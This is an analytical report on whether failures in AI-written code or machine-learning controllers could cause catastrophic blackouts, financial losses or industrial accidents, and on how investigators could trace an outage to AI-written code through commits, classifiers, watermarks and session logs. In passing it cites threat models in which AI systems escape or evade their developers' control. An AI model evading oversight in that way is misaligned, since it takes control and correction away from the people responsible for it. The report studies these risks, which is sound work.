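Texas had a longer failure in worse weather in February 2021, when about 12 million people lost power over five days of extreme cold, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. Rolling blackouts kept the whole grid from collapsing. The state's final count was 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia, The Texas Tribune (2022) reports. Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, counted a death only if a medical certifier had verified the link to the storm. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in one week, with a range of 426 to 978,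 according to KUT (2021). Neighbouring states had the same storm without widespread outages, and their deaths did not spike. The comparison suggests that losing power made the cold much deadlier, though the cold must have killed some Texans regardless.

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 lasted about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear excess in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 in Spain, with a range that includes zero. Both studies count deaths in the same country on the same days, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates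 would be.

Over the full week, the excess in Spain is no longer clear. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of very frail people by a few days, or seven days of ordinary variation may have hidden a small effect. In New York, however, mortality stayed high for the rest of the month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. That study also found that, after Hurricane Irma, mortality within a week was about 25 per cent higher among residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power than among residents of those that kept it. Since the same hurricane hit both groups, this is fairly good evidence that losing power itself kills people.

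### From the length of an outage to a number of deaths

A rough estimate of the deaths from a blackout is

extra deaths = P × b × d × r,

where P is the population in millions, b is the normal number of deaths per million people per day, d is the number of days and r is the proportional increase in deaths. García-García's model expected about 1,161 deaths a day in Spain, which has 48.6 million people according to *Blackout in Spain*, so b is about 24. A region of 50 million people would normally have

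50 × 24 × 5 = 6,000

deaths in five days. The table shows how many more there would be if a five-day blackout were as deadly as various real and simulated ones. The Texas row assumes that all 702 deaths were among the 12 million who lost power. The last two rows come from a simulation of blackouts during heat waves, and leave out the deaths that heat would have caused with the power on.

| Source of the increase | Increase in deaths | Extra deaths among 50 million people |
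|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 4% | about 250 |
| New York, 2003 | 28% | about 1,700 |
| Texas, 2021 | 49% | about 2,900 |
| Detroit heat wave, simulated | 133% | about 8,000 |
| Phoenix heat wave, simulated | 7,600% | about 460,000 |

Doubling the population or the number of days only doubles the estimated number of deaths, while using Phoenix's increase instead of Spain's multiplies it by about 1,800. A blackout affecting 50 million people would take about 30 days to cause 10,000 deaths at New York's rate, and more than six months at Spain's.

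In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (2023), Stone, Gronlund and colleagues simulated a five-day heat wave with a 48-hour blackout, after which power gradually returned over the other three days. They estimated 13,250 deaths in Phoenix, compared with 19 if the power stayed on. In the same blackout scenario, they estimated 221 deaths in Detroit and six in Atlanta.

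Existing studies relate deaths to outdoor temperature, so Stone's team converted the heat people would experience indoors into an equivalent outdoor temperature, using the relationship between the two when air conditioning works. But air conditioning keeps rooms cool on very hot days, so a small rise indoors corresponds to a much larger rise outdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's average exposure normally rises by 1°C when it gets 10°C hotter outside. The simulated blackout raised average exposure in Phoenix by 6.4°C, which would then count as 64°C of extra outdoor heat. In the mortality data for Phoenix, deaths rose by 21 per cent between 33.3°C and 40.6°C. The simulated increase in deaths is so much larger that it must depend on extending the relationship between temperature and deaths far beyond any temperature in those data.

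Stone and colleagues compare their simulated death rate of 0.9 per cent with the rate among the city's homeless people, about 1.6 per cent of whom died of heat in 2021. The comparison makes the estimate more plausible, but the homeless deaths occurred over a whole warm season, in a group whose health differs from the general population's.

The simulation also assumes everyone stays home, although many people would drive somewhere cooler and the government might open cooling centres. But it leaves out the effects of having fewer than 3,000 emergency beds for about 800,000 emergency visits. The true death toll could be far below 13,250. Still, thousands of deaths in Phoenix wouldn't be surprising, and a blackout across several very hot cities could kill 10,000 people.

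### Whether a software fault could last long enough

In milder weather, an accident would have to keep the power off for weeks to reach catastrophic scale. Engineers would probably fix it sooner, because a blackout is hard to miss and a faulty program usually leaves the lines and power stations intact. Spain's grid operator had restored 55 per cent of supply by 22:55 on the day of the blackout, and about 99 per cent of demand by 07:00 the next morning. Staff can also operate some equipment by hand, and after an accident they don't face an attacker who still has access and can change tactics in response to repairs.

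But these advantages can fail together. After a total grid collapse, engineers need a black start, in which a few power stations start without outside electricity and then supply the others. Coordinating this requires telephones and control computers, which also need power and may run the faulty software. In Spain, the blackout interrupted reports to the national mortality-monitoring system for a few days.

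Manual skills matter too. Suppose a fault disables 1,000 substations and crews can restart 100 a day by hand. The last customers get power back after ten days and the average customer after five. If New York's increase in deaths applied to 50 million people, there would be 336 extra deaths for each day that everyone was without power, so the total would be

336 × 5 = 1,680.

If only a fifth of the crews still know how to do the work, restoration takes 50 days and there are 8,400 extra deaths. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how forgotten skills could turn a large loss into a near-catastrophe.

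Destroyed equipment takes even longer to replace. Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, and residents went without power for an average of 84 days, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only nine of 68 hospitals had power again a month after the storm. The first official death toll was 64. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, a study for the island's government raised this to 2,975, and a later review put it at 3,000 to 3,500. Another estimate was 4,645.

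Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million people. In a region of 50 million, the same death rate as in the government's study would mean

2,975 ÷ 3.3 × 50 ≈ 45,000

deaths. The hurricane did much more than cut the power, but even if the blackout caused only a quarter of the deaths, the result would exceed 10,000. A blackout lasting months over a large region would therefore probably be catastrophic. The harder question is whether an accident could break enough equipment to cause one.

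*Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, shows how much damage a catastrophe might require. In its scenario, attackers damage 50 generators and black out 15 American states and Washington DC, leaving 93 million people without power, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Top $1 Trillion in Damage*. The estimated loss ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In Lloyd's own summary of the study (Lloyd's, 2015), experts predict more deaths as health and safety systems fail, water pumps stop and transport breaks down.

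An accident would have to do the same damage without anyone choosing the targets. Suppose 500 generators run the same controller, and a bad update tells all of them to do something destructive. If each has separate protection that fails one time in 100, the update destroys about

500 × 0.01 = 5

generators, a tenth of the number in the scenario. If the update also disables the protection, it could destroy all 500. A shared controller can thus remove the local limits on damage, but only if the protection shares its fault, which is the dependence that the beta-factor model measures. Slow wear is harder to stop. In Arnold and Toner's turbine scenario, no single command need look dangerous, so a device that trips at a fixed limit might never act.

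### A trillion-dollar loss without a blackout

Financial damage could grow very large without many deaths. Lloyd's has also modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system and estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years. That is 500 times the estimate for the Microsoft 365 outage, but the comparison is loose because the Microsoft figure covers lost working time, while the payment-system figure covers years of lost output across 107 countries.

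The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the scenario, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion according to Infosecurity Magazine. A simple average of three such numbers would be at least

(2.2 + 2.2 + 16) ÷ 3 = $6.8 trillion,

so Lloyd's must have given the worst version much less weight. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports a probability of about 3.3 per cent, or once in 30 years. That is a probability for an attack, and it would be a mistake to use it for an accident. A payment bug that engineers reverse by the evening would cost a small fraction of these sums. An accident could come closer if it corrupted records for weeks before anyone noticed, because the backups might then contain the same errors.

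### What one chemical plant can do

The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 shows that a failure at a single plant can kill thousands of people within hours. About 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* reports that the gas spread about seven kilometres and reached more than half a million people.

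Estimates of the Bhopal death toll depend partly on the period they cover. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* reports that the leak killed more than 3,800 people. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days, plus 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The study of exposure before birth cites up to 30,000 deaths. Bhopal therefore reached catastrophic scale on any count that includes the later deaths, except perhaps the lowest.

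The Bhopal leak exposed half a million people, so a toll of 3,800 deaths means it killed about 0.8 per cent of them, and a toll of 10,000 means 2 per cent. At the same rates, a similar leak that reached 50,000 people would kill roughly 400 to 1,000, a large loss but far from catastrophic. So an accident on Bhopal's scale needs a very large store of volatile poison next to a city, as well as a failure of the equipment that should contain it.

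At Bhopal, the owner had cut staff, training and the upkeep of safeguards, including refrigeration for the stored methyl isocyanate. A faulty machine-learning controller could start a leak in such a plant, as could a faulty valve. German and Japanese chemical companies refused to store methyl isocyanate in large tanks, a precaution that limits how much gas can escape whatever controls the plant.

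### Heavy tails and short records

Most industrial accidents kill few people, and a handful account for a large share of the deaths. Statisticians say such losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as people's heights do. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* examined 105 major industrial accidents from 1971 to 2010. It singles out two as exceptionally severe: Bhopal in 1984, with an estimated 20,000 deaths, and Chernobyl in 1986, with about 4,000. A study of the record up to 1983 would have included neither accident.

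A common model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Among accidents that kill at least 100 people, the share that kill more than x is

(100 ÷ x)^α,

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one such accident in 10,000 kills more than 10,000 people. If α is 1, it is one in 100, and if α is 0.5, one in ten.

Suppose there have been 20 accidents with at least 100 deaths each and none with more than 10,000. If α is 1, a record like this would occur 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). If α is 0.5, it would still occur 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), so the record can't confidently rule out even the heaviest of the three tails. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of these accidents that kill more than 10,000 people is about 14 per cent. The sizes of the smaller accidents also give some evidence about α, but the largest accidents may not follow the same pattern. The amount of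 gas in a tank limits the tail, while a controller installed in thousands of plants could lengthen it.

The record for AI is even shorter, because coding agents have been in wide use for only about two years. By the 3/T rule used for the distillation column, two years without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 a year. What engineers know about grids and plants makes a rate that high very unlikely, but the clean record adds almost nothing to that evidence.

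### From accidents to a threat to civilisation

Even the last row of the blackout table, which is implausibly deadly, is well short of a million deaths. To threaten civilisation, an accident would have to hit many countries, last long enough to stop food and water supplies, and prevent repairs. Nobody seems to have explained step by step how an ordinary software fault could do all this, but several researchers still connect accidents to risks on that scale.

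Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), name accidents as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, competition and AI systems that escape control. They blame accidents on the complexity of AI and of the organisations that develop it, and argue that small failures could escalate. Their claim is broader than the prediction about AI-written code and controllers because it also covers a developer accidentally releasing a very dangerous AI system. The damage from such a release wouldn't be limited in the way that damage from a bad valve setting is, since the system itself might keep causing harm.

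*The AI Risk Spectrum* replies that staged deployment, safety testing and several layers of defence should greatly reduce accidents when organisations implement them properly. That is probably true, but the paper also says that AI developers often move fast instead of adopting the safety norms of high-stakes industries. Its reply is therefore a good argument that accidents are preventable, but it gives little reason to expect companies to prevent them.

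In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that no combination of current methods makes AI reliable enough for critical domains, and that failures by agents can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene. They warn that agents built on the same model may fail together, but say that evidence of this in deployed systems is limited. The harms they document, such as medical misdiagnoses, faulty legal briefs and financial losses, are much smaller than a catastrophe.

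A plant can be safe with an unreliable controller if it has separate safety equipment that doesn't share the controller's faults. This is a better answer to their concern than pointing out that AI systems have generally become more reliable. They acknowledge that improvement but say it has led companies to use AI much more, which could cancel the benefit.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that an existential catastrophe has to come in one event. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. On this view, a series of outages could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if each were survivable. Toby Ord, whom she quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". They disagree partly about definitions.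 If societies weakened for decades before one last failure, Ord could call that failure decisive, while Kasirzadeh could attribute the catastrophe to the harms that built up before it.

The more substantial objection is that people repair things. Suppose outages do $10 billion of lasting damage every year, and society repairs half of all outstanding damage each year. The unrepaired damage then levels off at $20 billion, because half of that equals the $10 billion of new damage. If people repair only a tenth each year, it levels off at $100 billion. Accumulation becomes dangerous when failures slow the repairs, for example by driving away skilled staff or exhausting public money, because the limit then keeps rising. Kasirzadeh's argument also covers social harms from AI in general, and outages would be only one contributor. So far, rich countries have had time to recover between blackouts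 and software outages, though Puerto Rico's power supply was still unreliable in rural areas years after the hurricane.

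## Whether a failure can be traced to AI-written code

A billion-dollar outage would support the prediction only if someone could establish what part AI had played in it. They would have to ask whether AI wrote the faulty lines, whether a person would have made the same mistake, and whether the failure would have happened if AI hadn't sped up the company's work. The answers can differ for a single outage. Suppose an engineer writes a bad line by hand, and a colleague approves it in two minutes because forty AI-written changes are waiting. The colleague might have caught the mistake if AI hadn't added so much code to review.

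### What a project's history shows

Programmers save their work in commits, sets of changes stored with the author's name and a short message. Some coding agents sign their commits, either by using their own account or adding a line that names the tool as co-author. When someone fixes a bug, researchers can find the commit that last changed the affected lines before the fix, a method that *Between the Commits* (2026) calls SZZ. If an agent signed that commit, AI probably introduced the bug.

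Tracing a fault to whoever last changed the faulty lines works badly in some cases. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed partly because its code did not check for the end of a list, and a check that was never written has no recorded author. An engineer who tidies a file is recorded as the last person to change its lines, even if someone else wrote them. Code copied into another project is recorded under the name of the person who copied it.

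Signatures are also optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that users of the coding agent Claude Code can replace its signature with any text, and that Cursor users can turn its signature off. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that open-source developers often mention AI tools but rarely state that AI wrote the code. Some keep the credit vague because they fear their peers' reaction.

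*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in public projects. Searching only for the tool's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. GitHub Copilot's settings files appeared in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5 per cent of commits. A lack of traces is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

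Session logs are better evidence because they can show what the user asked for, which files the agent read and what it changed. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) recommends linking these logs to commits. It also found that AI-written summaries of the logs obscured some of the agent's decisions, so investigators need the original logs.

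### Recognising AI-written code by its style

Without a signature or a log, an investigator could try a classifier, a program trained to tell AI-written code from human code. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 public projects and tested several classifiers. Given a random agent commit and a random human one, the best classifier rated the agent's as more likely to be AI-written about 86 per cent of the time. But agents had made only 5.9 per cent of the commits, and about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were human. It also missed half of the agents' commits.

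The classifier identified AI-written commits mostly from the messages attached to them. A typical message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When the classifier was given only the code and tested on commits of similar size, it did barely better than chance. This limits its use to an investigator, who needs to know who wrote a particular line. The classifiers also did poorly on tools that were not in their training data. One trained without Claude Code's commits caught 0.5 per cent of them.

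Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, tested classifiers on code from 77 models. When the test included new programming languages and new kinds of software, every classifier they had trained scored below random guessing. The best classifier also judged 58 per cent of the samples in which a model had rewritten or completed a person's code to be entirely AI-written. A lot of professional code is probably mixed in this way.

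Even a much better classifier would make many false accusations if most code were human. Suppose it is right about 90 per cent of AI-written files and 90 per cent of human-written ones, and AI wrote 200 of a company's 1,000 files. It correctly flags 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. The share of its positive results that are right is

180 ÷ (180 + 80) ≈ 69 per cent.

The table shows how the same classifier would do with other shares of AI-written code.

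| Share of files that AI wrote | Flagged files that AI wrote | Unflagged files that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 36% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

The share of AI-written code in the last row is close to the share at the company that He and colleagues studied. At that level, flagging a file as AI-written would add little to what an investigator already knew, and half of the unflagged files would also be AI-written.

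### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the maker of a model puts into its output. In code, the pattern can consist of choices that don't affect what the program does. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a watermark that uses the style of variable names and the choice between equivalent expressions, such as "a < b" and "b > a". These choices encode a 24-bit identifier, enough to distinguish about 17 million models. The detector still recovered the identifier 97.6 per cent of the time after eight variables were renamed.

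Choi and colleagues say that no watermark in use can reliably attribute code to a model. They also argue that no watermark of their kind can survive a complete rewrite by another language model. Other researchers train watermarks to withstand rewriting. *SWaRL* (2026) reports fairly good results against two small models. In *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the detector ranked marked code above unmarked code about 74 per cent of the time after rewriting by five models. These studies treat rewriting as an attack, but coding agents also rewrite old code during routine maintenance and could remove a watermark by accident.

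A watermark can mark a long file, but it can't show who wrote one faulty line in it, because a short piece of code can be written in too few ways to hold the identifier. Choi and colleagues also propose that the model's maker hold the secret key and run the check, although that company may be partly to blame for the failure.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of generative AI to mark its output. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how to do this for audio, images, video and text. The first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), treated software code as a special type of text and contained a request for advice on feasible ways to mark it.

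### Whether a person would have made the same mistake

Proof that AI wrote a bug doesn't show that using AI made the failure more likely. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested new AI-written versions of ten standard Linux tools with random input and found that they failed less often than the established versions. This result may not apply to a new payment system, because random input mainly reveals crashes and the AI had well-known tools to imitate. But it is a good reason not to assume that a person would have done better.

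If researchers knew the error rates, they could estimate AI's contribution. Suppose agents make a certain serious mistake in 2 changes out of 1,000 and engineers doing the same work make it in 1. The share of AI-written failures that exceeds the human rate is

(2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 50 per cent.

At least half of these failures would then not have happened if engineers had written the code. The share could be higher, because the engineers' one mistake might be in a different change from either of the agents' two. For the same reason, if the rates were equal, AI would not increase the total number of failures, but an engineer might still have avoided the bug behind a particular outage and written a different one elsewhere.

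For a single outage, investigators could give the original instructions and starting code to 20 engineers who had not heard about the failure, and have the same version of the model do the task 100 times. If 15 of the engineers made the mistake, it would be hard to blame AI for it. This could happen, since four of the 27 students in Knight and Leveson's experiment independently made the same error with angles. But the test requires the original instructions and the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn.

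The same arithmetic applies to the faster pace of work. At He's company, AI alone raised the number of changes per developer to about 1.5 times the earlier level, by the researchers' cautious estimate. If all changes are equally risky, the extra ones account for

(1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33 per cent

of the incidents, whoever wrote the faulty lines. Nobody could say which third. To find out whether haste contributed to a particular outage, investigators would have to look at how long the review took and which tests the team skipped. The theory that rushed patches caused outages in November 2026 needs this kind of evidence too.

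### Attempts to count the cases

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public register of vulnerabilities from AI-written code. (Vibe coding means accepting a model's code after reading little or none of it.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the researchers start from published security advisories, find the commit that fixed each flaw, and trace the flaw back to the commit that introduced it. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, AI agents examine the project's history and judge whether AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

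By 24 March 2026 the register had 78 cases from 46,831 advisories. Only 24 per cent of the advisories had a fix to trace, so these figures do not show that AI causes just 0.17 per cent of vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, warned in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the code in the remaining cases was not necessarily written by humans. He thinks the true number in open-source software is five to ten times as high. OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI, has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most of the AI signatures.

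The register counts vulnerabilities rather than accidents, and it can't show which tool is safest or whether AI-written code is getting worse. Claude Code has the most cases, but Zhao says this is mostly because it always leaves a signature. The monthly count rose from six in January to 35 in March, but the amount of AI-written code was also growing. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the team is building models to recognise AI-written code without signatures. These would reveal more cases, but probably with many false positives.

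The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also count incidents. Both depend on press reports, which the OECD monitor labels automatically.

OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* shows the limits of this approach. According to the entry, the startup had strongly encouraged its staff to use AI tools, then fired a developer who caused a major failure by releasing AI-written code to meet a tight deadline. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classes the failure as a disruption of "critical infrastructure", meaning the startup's own live system. A count of the monitor's infrastructure failures would therefore give this one the same weight as a national blackout. The summary doesn't name the company or state how long the failure lasted, what it cost or how many people it affected. The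 deadline suggests that haste contributed, but the entry doesn't show whether the developer would have made the same mistake without AI.

### Who can demand the evidence

Accident investigators have strong powers within narrow fields. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash, can subpoena records and publishes its findings, but it covers only transport. No American body does the same for email or payments. The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Bank examiners can read a bank's records but usually keep them confidential.

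Courts can order each side in a lawsuit to hand over documents, which could include a program's history and the logs of the tools that wrote it. Delta's case against CrowdStrike may produce such evidence, but many lawsuits settle before the public sees the documents.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, but this duty does not apply yet. A serious incident is a malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A machine-learning controller that protects a gas network would probably be covered. A payment program written by AI is not itself an AI system, and coding tools aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already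 have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But if code fails at a bank months after it was written, they will rarely learn that their model wrote it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A disaster counts only if the model contributed in a particular way, such as by helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. An ordinary bug in AI-written code would probably not qualify, even if it did as much damage as the CrowdStrike outage.

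The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including cloud services, as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove fault.

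A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim against it is plausible, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A company that doesn't comply risks a presumption that its product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so an airline could not use the directive to recover lost revenue. The directive also needs national laws to take effect. In June only Hungary had adopted one, and by 4 December Ireland had not published a draft.

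A court may be able to decide such a case without finding out who wrote the code, because the code is defective whether a person or a model introduced the defect. Authorship would matter more if the software company then tried to recover the money from the maker of its coding tool. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

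### Reasons to deny AI's role, and to exaggerate it

A company that sells AI tools, or has promised investors savings from them, has a reason to deny that AI caused its outage. Amazon disputed AI's role in its own failures, and it sells the agent involved in one of them. Other companies may prefer to blame AI because a faulty tool is less embarrassing than a manager's decision to cut testing time. Developers can also have a reason to deny AI's role or to blame it, depending on whether their employer encourages or forbids its use.

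Companies that sell safeguards benefit from alarm. *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, by the security firm AppSec Labs, cites the Georgia Tech research as "proof" that vibe coding without security testing is Russian roulette. The Georgia Tech register proves that flaws in AI-written code reach published software, but it doesn't compare AI-written code with human code or estimate the risk to a typical user.

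Denials need the same scrutiny, because a company can't reliably rule out AI involvement unless it keeps good enough records of its AI use. Microsoft at least traced its November outage to a particular fix, so it could look up how its engineers had written that fix.

### Records that would settle the question

Suppose a bank's payments stop in June because of a line of code added in January. To find out who wrote it, investigators need a record made when the code was saved, with the name and version of any model that contributed. Horikawa and colleagues recommend storing this record in signed data that survives later editing and merging, since a note in a commit message is too easy to lose. If an AI agent was involved, investigators also need its full session log, including the instructions it received. They could then check whether the agent misunderstood the task or the instructions were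 wrong, and give the same task to engineers.

To judge whether a change was rushed, investigators can use other records of when the reviewer opened and approved it, how many other changes were waiting, which tests ran, and why the team chose that release date. If an agent acted on the live system, its permissions and commands matter too. The bank should keep these records for as long as the code is in use. It also needs the same records for code that people wrote, including changes that never caused trouble, so that investigators can compare error rates.
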